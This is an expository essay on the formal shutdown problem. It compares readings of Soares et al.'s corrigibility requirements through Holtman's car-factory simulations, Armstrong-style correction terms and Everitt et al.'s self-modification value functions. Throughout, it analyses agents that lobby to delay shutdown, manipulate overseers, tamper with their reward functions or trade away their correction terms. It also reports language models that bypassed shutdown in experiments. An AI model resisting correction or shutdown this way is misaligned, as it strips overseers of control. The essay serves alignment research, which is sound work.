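# Corrigibility as imitating a base agent or as maximising its utility: the formal statements

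## What is a base agent, and what must a corrigible agent keep of it?

Some researchers want advanced artificial agents to be corrigible, meaning that they cooperate when their makers try to correct them, whether by switching them off or by giving them a new goal. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion and required at least four things of a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any new agent it builds must also be corrigible.

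Much of the formal work deals with a smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues chose the button as a model rather than a proposal for real machines, because shutdown is the crudest form of correction and so the simplest to model. The usual construction starts from an agent with some ordinary goal, called the base agent. Its designers then add a shutdown or goal-update mechanism to that goal to produce the modified agent. They want the modified agent to comply when someone presses the button, and otherwise to do its job as the base agent did. This last requirement can be read in two ways, and a design that satisfies one reading can fail the other.

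### How the base agent decides

The base agent is an expected-utility maximiser. Its utility function gives every possible course of events a number, with higher numbers for better ones. Since an action can have several possible results, the agent multiplies the utility of each result by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total. This can make it reckless. Suppose the utility function counts only the cars that a factory produces, and someone offers a bet that either quadruples production or ends it. The agent accepts if the chance of winning is above 25 per cent.

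The bet and the car factory used as the running example both come from Holtman's (2020) *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The agent running the factory can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars in each time step. People at first prefer petrol cars, which are cheaper. Later they discover the drawbacks, deliberate for a while, and press a button to stop petrol production. The press changes how the agent's output is scored but leaves the factory running. (Holtman suggests thinking of a new law against selling petrol cars, with the scores as profit margins.) The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the resources it saves to lobby for a later press.

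| Action in one step | Score before the press | Score after the press |
|---|---|---|
| Build ten petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build ten electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Build nine petrol cars and lobby | 18 | −18 |

Holtman's simulated factory runs for 25 steps, and he varies how long each act of lobbying delays the press. From here on, we use a simplified version in which the factory runs for ever and each act of lobbying delays the press by one step. Each act of lobbying therefore loses the agent 2, the difference between 20 and 18.

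Each column of scores is a reward function, a rule that scores a single time step. The scores before the press are the base reward, R_N, and those after it are the shutdown reward, R_S. The shutdown reward is named for the case where the button stops the agent, though here it rewards electric cars. To score a whole history, the agent adds up the rewards, giving later ones less weight. The discount factor, γ, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its full value, one two steps away for 0.81, and one ten steps away for about 0.35. The base utility, U_N, is the discounted sum of the base rewards over a history.

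A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation, for instance "build petrol cars until the press, then build electric ones". The value function, V, gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from a given state onwards, on the assumption that the agent acts as well as it can from there. Write p(x, a, y) for the probability that action a turns state x into state y, and R(x, y) for the reward on the way. Then

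V(x) = max over a of Σ_y p(x, a, y) · [R(x, y) + γ · V(y)].

The value of a state is the next reward plus 0.9 times the expected value of the next state, assuming the agent takes the best available action. The agent's policy is to always take that action.

The factory needs only two values for now. An agent that scores everything by R_N, for ever, builds petrol cars for ever:

20 + 0.9 · 20 + 0.81 · 20 + … = 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200.

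An agent that scores everything by R_S builds electric cars forever, and its future is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. Both 200 and 100 satisfy the formula for V, since 200 = 20 + 0.9 × 200 and 100 = 10 + 0.9 × 100.

### Why such an agent resists correction

Suppose people can switch the base agent off or overwrite its goal. The agent judges both events by R_N, its only standard. A stopped factory earns no reward, so switching the agent off lowers the value of its future from 200 to 0. If people replace R_N with R_S, its successor will build electric cars, which earn 10 a step under R_N, and the value falls from 200 to 100. The agent would therefore give up as much as 200 to prevent the shutdown and 100 to prevent the replacement.

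An agent may resist correction even if it knows what its makers intended. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises some utility U and learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Switching to U* rates poorly by U, so the agent has a reason to prevent the switch, and perhaps to hide that its goal is U. In the worst case, it would act as if it maximised U* until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

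An obvious repair is to write the press into the goal, so that the full reward R is R_N before the press and R_S after it, with nothing added. This modified agent obeys the button by switching to electric cars as soon as someone presses it, but it still has a reason to prevent the press. If it builds ten petrol cars in the last step before the press is due, it gets 20 now and a future worth 100 from the next step on, for a total of 20 + 0.9 · 100 = 110. If it lobbies once instead, it gets 18 now and faces the same situation one step later, for a total of 18 + 0.9 · 110 = 117. The same comparison recurs at each step, so the best plan is to lobby in every step from then on, which is worth 18 / (1 − 0.9) = 180, and the press never comes. Holtman's simulations show similar behaviour in the 25-step factory. When one act of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent builds petrol cars for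 five steps and then lobbies step after step.

Soares and colleagues argue against penalising the agent for lobbying, and against penalties for deception and manipulation generally. A penalty leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the agent has a reason to look for ways to influence people that the written definition of "manipulation" misses. Even if it finds none, the designers have built an agent that looks for them. Soares and colleagues would prefer an agent with no such incentive.

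Researchers disagree about how many agents have this incentive. Soares and colleagues held that almost any utility function produces it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the general argument is missing a premise. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals but not the whole set, which can include respect for human preferences. That seems right about agents in general, but it does not help with the factory, where the reward function counts only cars. It is also of limited help in the case that motivates corrigibility, where the programmers have left something important out of the goal, because an agent can weigh human preferences against self-preservation only if its goal includes those preferences.

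Experiments on language models are only loosely relevant here, since nobody wrote out a reward function for those models to maximise. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) bypassed the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Later tests by a team at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down, so unclear instructions may explain much of the original result.

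### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues turned the shutdown problem into a problem of writing a utility function. The programmers have U_N, a first attempt at stating their goals, which may be wrong. They also have a shutdown utility, U_S, which rewards shutting down. (The authors grant that writing a good U_S would be difficult in its own right.) Out of these two the programmers must make a single utility U, and U must meet at least five requirements:

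1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. "Otherwise, a U-agent should maximize U_N."

The ban on causing the press is needed because trying to stop the lobbying with a higher reward after the press can make the agent seek the press. Holtman tested this with his agent, which normally gets 1 for each electric car. When he raised the reward after the press to 2, the same as for a petrol car before the press, the agent stopped lobbying. At 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot reach the button might do deliberate harm so that its programmers press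 it.

The trouble arises because a utility function expresses the same preferences if we add a constant to every score or multiply every score by the same positive number. Such changes to U_S don't affect what the agent does after the press, but they matter a great deal before it, when the agent compares a future scored by U_N with one scored by U_S.

In 2015 the authors knew of no utility function that met all five requirements. Later papers still use the list as a standard. Nayebi (2026) restates it as his definition of corrigibility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) claims that its method meets the first three requirements and the last, with an extension for the one about subagents.

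### What the fifth requirement is for

The first four requirements concern the button and obedience to it. An agent whose utility function rewards inactivity under all circumstances meets all four. It is inactive after the press, as required. It has no reason to prevent or cause the press, because its utility is the same either way, and it builds no subagents that could disobey. But such an agent is useless, and only the requirement that the agent otherwise maximise U_N rules it out.

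In the factory example, this agent uses R_S from the first step. It builds electric cars before and after the press, and its future is worth 100 whenever the press comes, so it never lobbies. It is easy to correct because it gives up its original job before anyone asks it to. People still want petrol cars before the press, and by R_N the agent earns 10 in each of those steps when it could earn 20.

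Other statements of the shutdown problem include a similar requirement. *ShutdownMod* (2026) expresses it in one adjective, defining the problem as building *useful* agents that do not resist being shut down. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks that the agent "otherwise pursue goals competently", and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) requires that it pursue its objectives effectively when nobody is shutting it down. "Competently" and "effectively" allow some loss of performance, whereas "maximize", taken literally, does not.

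The agent must maximise U_N, even though its designers do not trust that function, because it is the best description of the job they have so far. The button is there in case the description turns out to be wrong. Until then, an agent that departed from U_N on its own initiative would be replacing its designers' mistakes with its own.

The requirement to maximise U_N "otherwise" can be read in two ways. The imitation reading requires the modified agent to do what the base agent would do in its position. The maximising reading requires it to take whichever of its available actions has the best consequences by U_N, given that the modified agent is the one acting. The readings can differ because those consequences include a possible press, after which the modified agent will stop serving U_N. The base agent has no such change ahead of it and goes on building petrol cars whatever happens to the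 button. Soares and colleagues noticed that the phrase was loose, and after proving a theorem about their own design they claimed to meet the fifth requirement only "for an appropriate interpretation" of it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, uses both readings in consecutive sentences. His agent always chooses the same next action as an agent that has only the current goal, and "therefore", until an update happens, it takes the actions that fully optimise expected utility by that goal.

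## What can maximising the base utility mean for an agent that may be shut down?

The modified agent must choose actions before it knows whether anyone will press the button, and if someone does, it will then pursue U_S. To rank its actions by U_N, it needs a way to score futures in which someone presses the button. Neither the fifth requirement nor later paraphrases of it provide one. *Corrigibility Transformation*, for instance, describes the agent as "otherwise optimizing for some utility function".

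Soares and colleagues use a model in which the agent acts twice. It first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes o, which includes whether they pressed it and possibly other information. The agent then takes a second action, a₂. U_N(a₁, o, a₂) is the base utility of the whole sequence, and p(o; a₁) is the probability of observing o after a₁. The agent chooses the second action that maximises U_S if the programmers pressed the button and U_N otherwise. A₂(a₁, o) denotes this choice.

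The first action is harder, because "maximise U_N" can mean at least three things.

(a) In the *real-future sense*, the agent predicts what will actually happen, including its own obedience after a press, and scores all of it by U_N. It maximises

E[U_N; a₁] = Σ_o p(o; a₁) · U_N(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)).

(b) In the *no-press sense*, the agent counts only the futures in which nobody presses the button, and scales up their probabilities so that they add up to one. It maximises

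E[U_N | no press; a₁] = Σ_(o without a press) p(o; a₁) · U_N(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)) / P(no press; a₁).

(c) In the *unchanged-goal sense*, the agent counts every future at its real probability but assumes that it will go on maximising U_N in all of them, whatever happens to the button. It maximises

Σ_o p(o; a₁) · max over a₂ of U_N(a₁, o, a₂).

A two-step version of the car factory, without discounting, shows the difference. If the agent builds ten petrol cars in the first step, it earns 20 and the button has a 50 per cent chance of being pressed. If it lobbies instead, it earns 18 and the chance falls to 10 per cent. In the second step it builds electric cars, worth 10, if the button has been pressed, and petrol cars, worth 20, if not.

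| Sense | Value of building petrol cars first | Value of lobbying first |
|---|---|---|
| Real-future | 0.5 · 40 + 0.5 · 30 = 35 | 0.9 · 38 + 0.1 · 28 = 37 |
| No-press | 40 | 38 |
| Unchanged-goal | 0.5 · 40 + 0.5 · 40 = 40 | 0.9 · 38 + 0.1 · 38 = 38 |

Only the agent that maximises in the real-future sense lobbies. The other two senses give the same values here because the press gives no information about anything else and does not affect how many petrol cars the factory could build.

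### Scoring the future that will really happen

The real-future sense is the most literal one, and it fits the maximising reading: the agent takes the action with the best consequences by U_N, given that it is the modified agent and will obey the button. In the endless factory, where each act of lobbying delays the press by one step, we can work out when lobbying pays. (The calculation is ours; Holtman does not give it.)

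Suppose the agent will start building electric cars d steps from now, and that it has a single chance to lobby, in the current step. Lobbying costs 2 straight away. In return, the agent spends one more step on petrol cars, which earn 20, where it would have spent it on electric cars, which earn 10 by R_N. That step is d steps away, so the gain is worth 10 · 0.9^d now. The agent therefore lobbies if

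10 · 0.9^d > 2,

which holds for every d up to 15. At 15 steps the gain is worth 2.06 and at 16 steps it is worth 1.85.

An agent that can lobby in any step does better to wait, because lobbying adds one step of petrol production whenever it happens, and a later cost weighs less. The agent therefore puts off lobbying until the last step before the press is due, as the modified agent with no correction does. The two agents make the same calculation because an electric car happens to earn the same under R_N as under R_S.

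Taken literally, the fifth requirement conflicts with the second, which forbids any incentive to prevent the press. The agent also has a reason to remove its own obedience. One step before the press, its future is worth 110 by U_N if it does not lobby, but would be worth 200 if it could rewrite itself to keep building petrol cars after the press. It would therefore give up as much as 90 to rewrite itself.

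The same behaviour can arise outside the factory. Thorstad sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. Under six assumptions about how the agent forms preferences and plans, it reliably prevents or causes the press, whichever leads to the future it prefers. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of its choice, not about the choice itself. In the factory, lobbying uses up a petrol car, so an agent with a single chance to lobby does not take it when the press is 16 steps away.

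Ranking the requirements to avoid the conflict would rule out some harmless actions. The agent would first exclude every action that makes a press less likely and then maximise U_N among the rest, but harmless actions can also make a press less likely. Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subagent corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the agent itself is corrigible. To allow this while forbidding lobbying, the designer would have to define manipulation, and the rule would then face the same objection as penalties for manipulation.

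Thornley's theorem covers only agents that prefer one of the two futures, so it does not rule out an agent that is indifferent between them. Such an agent has no reason to prevent or cause the press. Soares and colleagues tried to build one.

### Supposing that nobody presses the button

One approach is to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. If this reward equals the highest U_N the agent could get without a button press, the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. This works in a small enough world, but in a larger one the agent's prospects change over time. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery will now have a lot to lose from a shutdown.

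They therefore made the payment depend on what the agent has done, using a technique that Armstrong had proposed. The combined utility is

U = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if someone does,

with the correction term

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part of the correction gives the agent the utility it could have expected without a press, so that it has no reason to prevent one. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from U_S, so that it has no reason to cause one. In the two-step factory, take U_S to be 10 for building electric cars after the press. The correction is then 40 − 10 = 30 if the agent built ten petrol cars first, and 38 − 10 = 28 if it lobbied. With or without a press, the agent ends up with 40 if it built petrol cars and 38 if it lobbied.

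The definition isn't circular, even though the expected value of U_S depends on the agent's second action, which the agent chooses by U, and U contains f. Because f is the same number for every second action, it can't change which of them is best. After a press, the agent therefore does what is best by U_S, which also shows that it obeys the button.

To see what the agent maximises in its first action, let q be the probability of a press after a₁. Then

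E[U; a₁] = (1 − q) · E[U_N | no press; a₁] + q · (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁)).

By the definition of f, the bracket equals E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Both terms now contain the same expectation, with weights that add up to one, so

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁].

The probability q has dropped out, so the agent will not give up any U_N to change it. This is the central theorem of the 2015 paper. Soares and colleagues conclude that the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-maximiser would if it believed nobody would press the button. The agent meets the fifth requirement in the no-press sense but not in the real-future sense, because it does not maximise E[U_N; a₁].

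The agent never gives up utility merely to change q, but it can still have a reason to arrange which outcomes lead to a press. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that just watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. Suppose the agent can also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, an unpressed button means that the coin landed heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if building it reduced U_N by any amount less than 5. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but it ensures that the button is pressed whenever the coin lands tails, and the agent leaves futures with a press out of its calculation.

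Holtman put a version of this gamble into his simulated factory. In the third time step, the agent can either build ten petrol cars as usual or build the arm and place a bet. If it wins, it makes 20 cars. If it loses, it makes none and the arm presses the button, three steps before people would have pressed it. Holtman switched lobbying off for this test and ran it with five different chances of winning.

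| Chance of winning | Agent with no correction term | Agent with the 2015 term | Agent with Holtman's own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | no bet | bet | no bet |
| 0.4 | no bet | bet | no bet |
| 0.5 | no bet | bet | either |
| 0.6 | no bet | bet | bet |
| 0.7 | bet | bet | bet |

The three columns match the three senses. The agent with no correction term again behaves like one that maximises in the real-future sense, because electric cars earn the same reward under both reward functions. If it loses a bet, it loses ten cars and three steps of petrol production, worth 10 · (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729), or about 24. By our calculation it should bet only when its chance of winning is above 0.69, which agrees with the simulation. The agent with the 2015 term bets at every probability tested. If nobody has pressed the button, it must have won, so in its calculation the bet always produces 20 cars. With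 Holtman's own term, the agent decides by the odds alone, as the unchanged-goal sense requires. An even bet yields ten cars on average, the same as not betting.

In this test the arm is free and comes with the bet, so at 0.5 and above Holtman's agent may still build it, which breaks the third requirement. Holtman argues that designers can prevent this by making the arm expensive and letting the agent place the bet without it. This would work for his agent, which gains nothing from the arm, but not reliably for the agent with the 2015 term, because the arm makes a bad bet look good to that agent.

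Soares and colleagues expect worse behaviour in richer settings. Since the chance of winning hardly matters, the agent could take wild gambles and arrange for its own shutdown in all but the best outcome. If it can't reach the button, it might commit itself to doing damage whenever things go badly, so that people press it. Conversely, an agent that expects people to shut it down after an outcome that scores very high on U_N has a reason to change those people so that they won't.

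The no-press sense is also undefined when the press is certain. An expectation conditional on no press is a sum over the futures without a press, divided by their total probability. If there are no such futures, that is zero divided by zero. This happens all the time in Holtman's factory, where the agent knows exactly when the press will come. To run the 2015 term, he had to assign the undefined value a number, and he chose zero. The agent then lobbied for a later press at every level of lobbying power he reports for this test. He adds that no other constant would have created the right balance.

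He also tried dropping both conditions, so that the correction became E[U_N; a₁] − E[U_S; a₁]. This stopped the lobbying when the agent had little power to shift the press. With more power, the agent lobbied for an earlier press, because this correction counts the last action before the press a second time. If that action was lobbying, it produced nine petrol cars, worth 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, so the agent got an unintended bonus of 36. Discounting makes this bonus worth more the sooner the press comes. Holtman's own correction term avoids the problem by starting both expectations at the moment of the press.

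If a press is very likely but not certain, the expectation of U_N conditional on no press is still defined, but it can be a poor guide for the agent. Suppose people will almost certainly press the button, and the most likely thing to stop them is a power cut. An agent that maximises U_N conditional on no press will then plan for a power cut, however rare power cuts are.

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might help, but leave the details to later work. In the gamble, the agent would consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button and the bet had turned out as it did. A lost bet would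 still be lost in that counterfactual, so the arm would no longer improve the odds.

### Supposing that the goal never changes

The unchanged-goal sense removes the same error in another way. The agent includes the lost bets and the presses in its calculation at their real probabilities. Its only false assumption is that it will still be maximising U_N after the press.

The theory of self-modification already included this kind of agent. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that choose, at each step, both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function they will have in the next step. The model deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do, because if an agent that could make any change at any time refrains from harmful ones, a less capable agent should be no worse.

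An agent like this has to decide how to value a future in which it may have changed. Everitt and colleagues define three value functions. Here u_t is the agent's utility function now, at step t, and u_{k+1} is the one it will have after a later step k.

- The *hedonistic* value is the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_{k+1}. The agent scores each later step by whatever utility function it will have by then.
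- The *ignorant* value is the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t, on the assumption that the present policy chooses all later actions.
- The *realistic* value is the expected sum of γ^(k−t) · u_t, on the assumption that each later action comes from the policy the agent will really have at that time.

For each value function, Everitt and colleagues prove what an agent that maximises it will do to itself.

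| Value function | Scores later steps by | Expects later actions from | Attitude to changing itself | Sense of maximising U_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its later utility function | either policy | seeks it | none |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | unchanged-goal |
| Realistic | its present utility function | its later policy | avoids harmful changes | real-future |

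We added the last column, which applies the 2016 results somewhat outside their original scope. Everitt and colleagues consider only changes that the agent makes to itself, whereas people press the button. The value functions still apply because a press also changes which goal guides the later actions.

Their example of a hedonistic agent is a chess program that earns a reward for winning. It discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. This is the best action by the hedonistic value, because every later step then scores 1 whatever happens on the board. With γ = 0.9, its future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, the maximum. Such an agent does not maximise its original utility in any sense.

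The modified agent with no correction term partly behaves this way, because it scores the steps after the press by R_S. That is why Holtman could make it seek the press by raising the reward for electric cars. This way of scoring also matters for an impossibility result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proposition that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements across a certain class of decision problems if the agent maximises its discounted sum. In these problems, the agent can take an action that replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as the highest ordinary reward. An agent that adds up the rewards it will receive has an obvious reason to take that action, but an agent that scores the future by its present goal does not, so the proposition doesn't settle what the latter could achieve.

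A chess program that used the realistic value would leave the bug alone. It would foresee that its later self, content with any result, would play badly and so do worse by its present goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy only modifies itself in ways that keep its actions optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain in value to do so. Everitt and colleagues' proof does not need this requirement, because it covers every optimal policy, however ties are broken.

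Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only for realistic agents, but they judge harm by the agent's first utility function. They acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist if the designers got that function wrong and want to change it, which is again the conflict between the second and fifth requirements. In the factory, one step before the press, a realistic agent values lobbying at 117 and building petrol cars at 110.

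An ignorant agent has no such reason to lobby. It expects to build petrol cars for ever, so it values building them now at 200 and lobbying at 18 + 0.9 · 200 = 198. The ignorant value does not depend on which policy the agent will have next, so the agent is indifferent between two actions that differ only in that respect.

Everitt and colleagues consider this indifference a defect, because the agent may damage itself without noticing. Suppose that some action in the factory earns 21 at once but wrecks the agent's reward function, so that it never builds another car. The action is really worth 21, but the ignorant agent values it at 21 + 0.9 · 200 = 201, which is 1 more than building petrol cars. A rule that the agent may change itself only for a strict gain would not help, because the agent believes it is making one.

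*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the comparison to changes that people make. Its example is a small grid world with rocks, diamonds and a user. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Two tiles also let the agent alter its own rewards. A standard learning agent uses the tiles to get rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent of the realistic kind avoids both the user and the tiles, and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its present goal does not avoid the user, so its reward function is corrected and it gathers diamonds.

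The last two agents score the future by the same current reward function and differ only in their prediction of who will be acting later. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* says the choice between them depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it. For a corrigible agent, letting the user change the reward function matters more, but the wrecked factory shows that protecting it from accidents also matters.

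The agent's indifference to correction also depends on conditions. One condition is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. If others can see the agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it, the agent may have a reason to influence that goal. The factory's button raises a similar problem. Suppose suppliers hear of the press and cut their deliveries, so that even an agent still trying to build petrol cars could make only five per step. Each step after the press would then be worth 10 by R_N, however the agent behaved. The two-step calculation in the unchanged-goal sense would give 35 for building petrol cars first and 37 for lobbying, the same as in the real-future sense, so the agent would lobby. An agent that maximised in the no-press sense would not lobby, because it leaves the press and its consequences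 out of its calculation.

When there are no such side effects, the unchanged-goal sense avoids both lobbying and bets against the odds, but it requires the modified agent to predict falsely that it will go on maximising U_N whatever happens to the button. The same prediction is true for the base agent.

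## What does it mean to imitate the base agent?

Under the imitation reading, the modified agent must do what the base agent would do in its place. "In its place" needs a definition because the two agents have different goals, and an agent's goal is part of how it is built. Holtman defines it by treating the goal as a physical component of the world, so that one can imagine swapping that component and leaving everything else unchanged.

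### A reward function inside the world

A state of the world in Holtman's model has two parts. The part r is the reward function physically stored in the agent's core, and x is everything else, including the cars, the button, the people and their opinions, the agent's sensors and machines, and a record of the past. Holtman writes the state as rx and the state one step later as sy. Because s can differ from r, the model allows the agent, people, accidents or attackers to change the reward function.

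The probability p(rx, a, sy) that action a turns rx into sy covers the whole pair, so a single function describes how cars get built, how people decide, and whether the core stays the same. An action is a set of commands to any machines that might exist, and commands to a machine that does not exist have no effect. All agents therefore choose from the same set of actions, whatever their goals, so it makes sense to ask whether two agents choose the same action.

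The agent acts on whatever reward function it finds in its core:

π(rx) = the action a that maximises Σ_sy p(rx, a, sy) · [r(rx, sy) + γ · V(r, sy)].

The value function now has two inputs:

V(c, rx) = Σ_sy p(rx, π(rx), sy) · [c(rx, sy) + γ · V(c, sy)].

Here c is the function that scores the future, and r is the function that decides what the agent does next. The agent keeps c fixed throughout the calculation, even where it predicts that its core will change. It uses its current reward function to score what its later selves will do, as the realistic value function requires. In the endless car factory, the two inputs give four values:

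| | Core holds R_N (petrol cars for ever) | Core holds R_S (electric cars for ever) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by R_N | 200 | 100 |
| Scored by R_S | −200 | 100 |

Under R_N, a core that holds R_S scores 100 less than one that holds R_N, so an agent with R_N in its core has an incentive to keep it there.

This incentive cannot appear in a model that keeps the reward function outside the world. Holtman calls such a function Platonic. Nothing that happens can alter it, so even a superintelligent agent would put no resources into protecting it. The lack of protective behaviour in the model is therefore not evidence of how a real machine would behave. In the comments under *New paper*, the post announcing the design, Holtman places Platonic agents close to the ignorant agents of Everitt and colleagues. Both plan as if their goal will never change, although only the Platonic agent's goal is actually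 fixed.

In 2015, Soares and colleagues found that their corrected agent had no incentive to preserve its own shutdown behaviour. Holtman uses the distinction to attribute part of this negative result to their Platonic model. That model can't account for all of it, because the problem partly remains in Holtman's own model, where an agent with his correction term is indifferent between building a second production line that it can stop and building one that it can't.

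Holtman's model treats the agent's reward function as part of the world but keeps its discount factor and planning process outside. The model can therefore show whether an agent protects its goal, but not whether it protects its ability to plan.

### Exchanging the core

The core of the modified agent holds the full reward R from start to finish. R is one function with three cases:

R = R_N if nobody has pressed the button in x,

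R = R_S + f if someone has just pressed it,

R = R_S if someone pressed it earlier,

where f is the correction term. The press is an event in x. It changes which case of R applies, but it does not touch the core.

Holtman's version of the fifth requirement, which he labels D5, is then

π(Rx) = π(R_N x) for every x in which nobody has pressed the button.

The left side is the action that the modified agent takes in x. To find the action on the right, we keep the same x, replace R with R_N in the core, and work out what the resulting agent does. The stock of cars, the state of the public debate, the laws of physics, the discount factor and the past all stay the same. If the factory has already lobbied twice, for example, we work out what the base agent would do next if it took over that factory.

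Two matching statements cover obedience to the button:

(D1.1) π(Rx) = π(R_S x) for every x in which someone has just pressed the button,

(D1.2) π(Rx) = π(R_S x) for every x in which someone pressed it earlier.

They are separate because R includes the correction term only when the button is pressed, and we still have to prove that adding it this once does not distort the agent's choice.

Three simple agents show why a design needs both halves of the definition.

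| What the core holds | Matches the R_N agent before the press? | Matches the R_S agent from the press on? |
|---|---|---|
| R_N alone | yes | no, it goes on building petrol cars |
| R_S alone | no, it builds electric cars from the start | yes |
| R with no correction term | no, it lobbies when the press is due | yes |

The last agent comes close, since it fails D5 only in the steps in which it lobbies.

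The imitation and maximising readings differ by a single symbol in this notation. We find the base agent's action by scoring the future after the next step with V(R_N, R_N y), where R_N is used both to score the future and to choose later actions. We would find the action that is best by R_N for the modified agent with V(R_N, Ry), because the agent that acts later has R in its core. If the agent builds petrol cars one step before the press is due, the first value is 200 and the second is 100.

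Exact equality also requires a rule for ties. Suppose that electric cars earned 20 a step under R_N, the same as petrol cars. Two agents could then both act optimally but break the tie differently, and D5 would fail for that reason alone. Holtman therefore makes every agent choose among equally good actions by the same fixed rule. One such rule picks the shortest sequence of commands and, among equally short ones, the first in alphanumerical order.

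Before applying that rule, the agent must prefer actions that leave its core exactly as it is. Holtman's simulation shows why. Before the press, his agent could change the reward for each electric car, normally 1, without losing any production. The agent was indifferent to raising it to 1.5, because a petrol car earns 2 and the factory would go on building petrol cars. It refused to raise it to 2 or more. The change to 1.5 does no harm, but afterwards the core no longer holds R, and D5 applies only to a core that does. With this preference, the agent never makes such a change if an equally good action leaves the core alone.

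D5 covers every state x before the press, including states that never occur. Suppose the people in the factory's world are happy with petrol cars and will never press the button. The modified agent with no correction term then builds petrol cars forever, as the base agent does. This agent would satisfy a definition limited to the states that occur, even though it would start lobbying if the people changed their minds. Designers install a button because they can't predict which states will occur.

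States that never occur also matter for the agent's planning. To evaluate an action, the agent has to predict what it would do in the states the action could lead to, even if it ends up choosing something else. If the two agents behaved differently in those states, they could value the action differently and so behave differently in states that do occur. Everitt and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, that a realistic agent makes only harmless changes to itself along the history its own actions produce. In histories it never reaches, a later version of the agent may act badly.

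Holtman's second paper of 2020 replaces the three statements with one. In its setup, people can upload a new reward function as often as they like. The statement requires that in every state the agent take the action that an agent with only the latest uploaded reward function would take. It has no separate cases for before and after a button press. It is simpler partly because the paper does not mathematically treat the preservation of the agent's overall reward function.

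### The conditions for exact equality

Holtman proves the three statements for an agent with his own correction term, under three conditions on the agent and its world.

C1 requires the chosen action to preserve the reward function with certainty, in every state x and whichever of R, R_N and R_S is in the core. An action that leaves even a one-in-a-billion chance of a corrupted core does not qualify. No physical computer meets this standard exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal that a well-protected machine can approach.

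Holtman gives two fanciful examples of how C1 can fail. In one, a weasel gets into the core and chews the wiring, and no available action can stop it. In the other, the agent could protect its core but chooses not to, because a cat offers it petrol cars in return for deleting its correction term. In the simulation, the agent refuses four cars and accepts six, and its successor then lobbies against the pressing of the stop button. When Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent refuses 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. But a very large penalty would make the agent divert resources to guarding its core against remote dangers such as meteorites.

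C2 requires that if the core holds the same function before and after a step, the reward for going from x to y is the same whichever function that is. A rule that counts new cars meets this condition. A bonus for every step in which the core holds R would violate it, though a designer might be tempted to add one to make the agent protect R. Holtman's penalty for changing the core is compatible with C2 because it applies only to steps in which the core changes.

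C3 is the same condition for physics: for any x, a and y,

p(rx, a, ry) has the same value for r = R, r = R_N and r = R_S.

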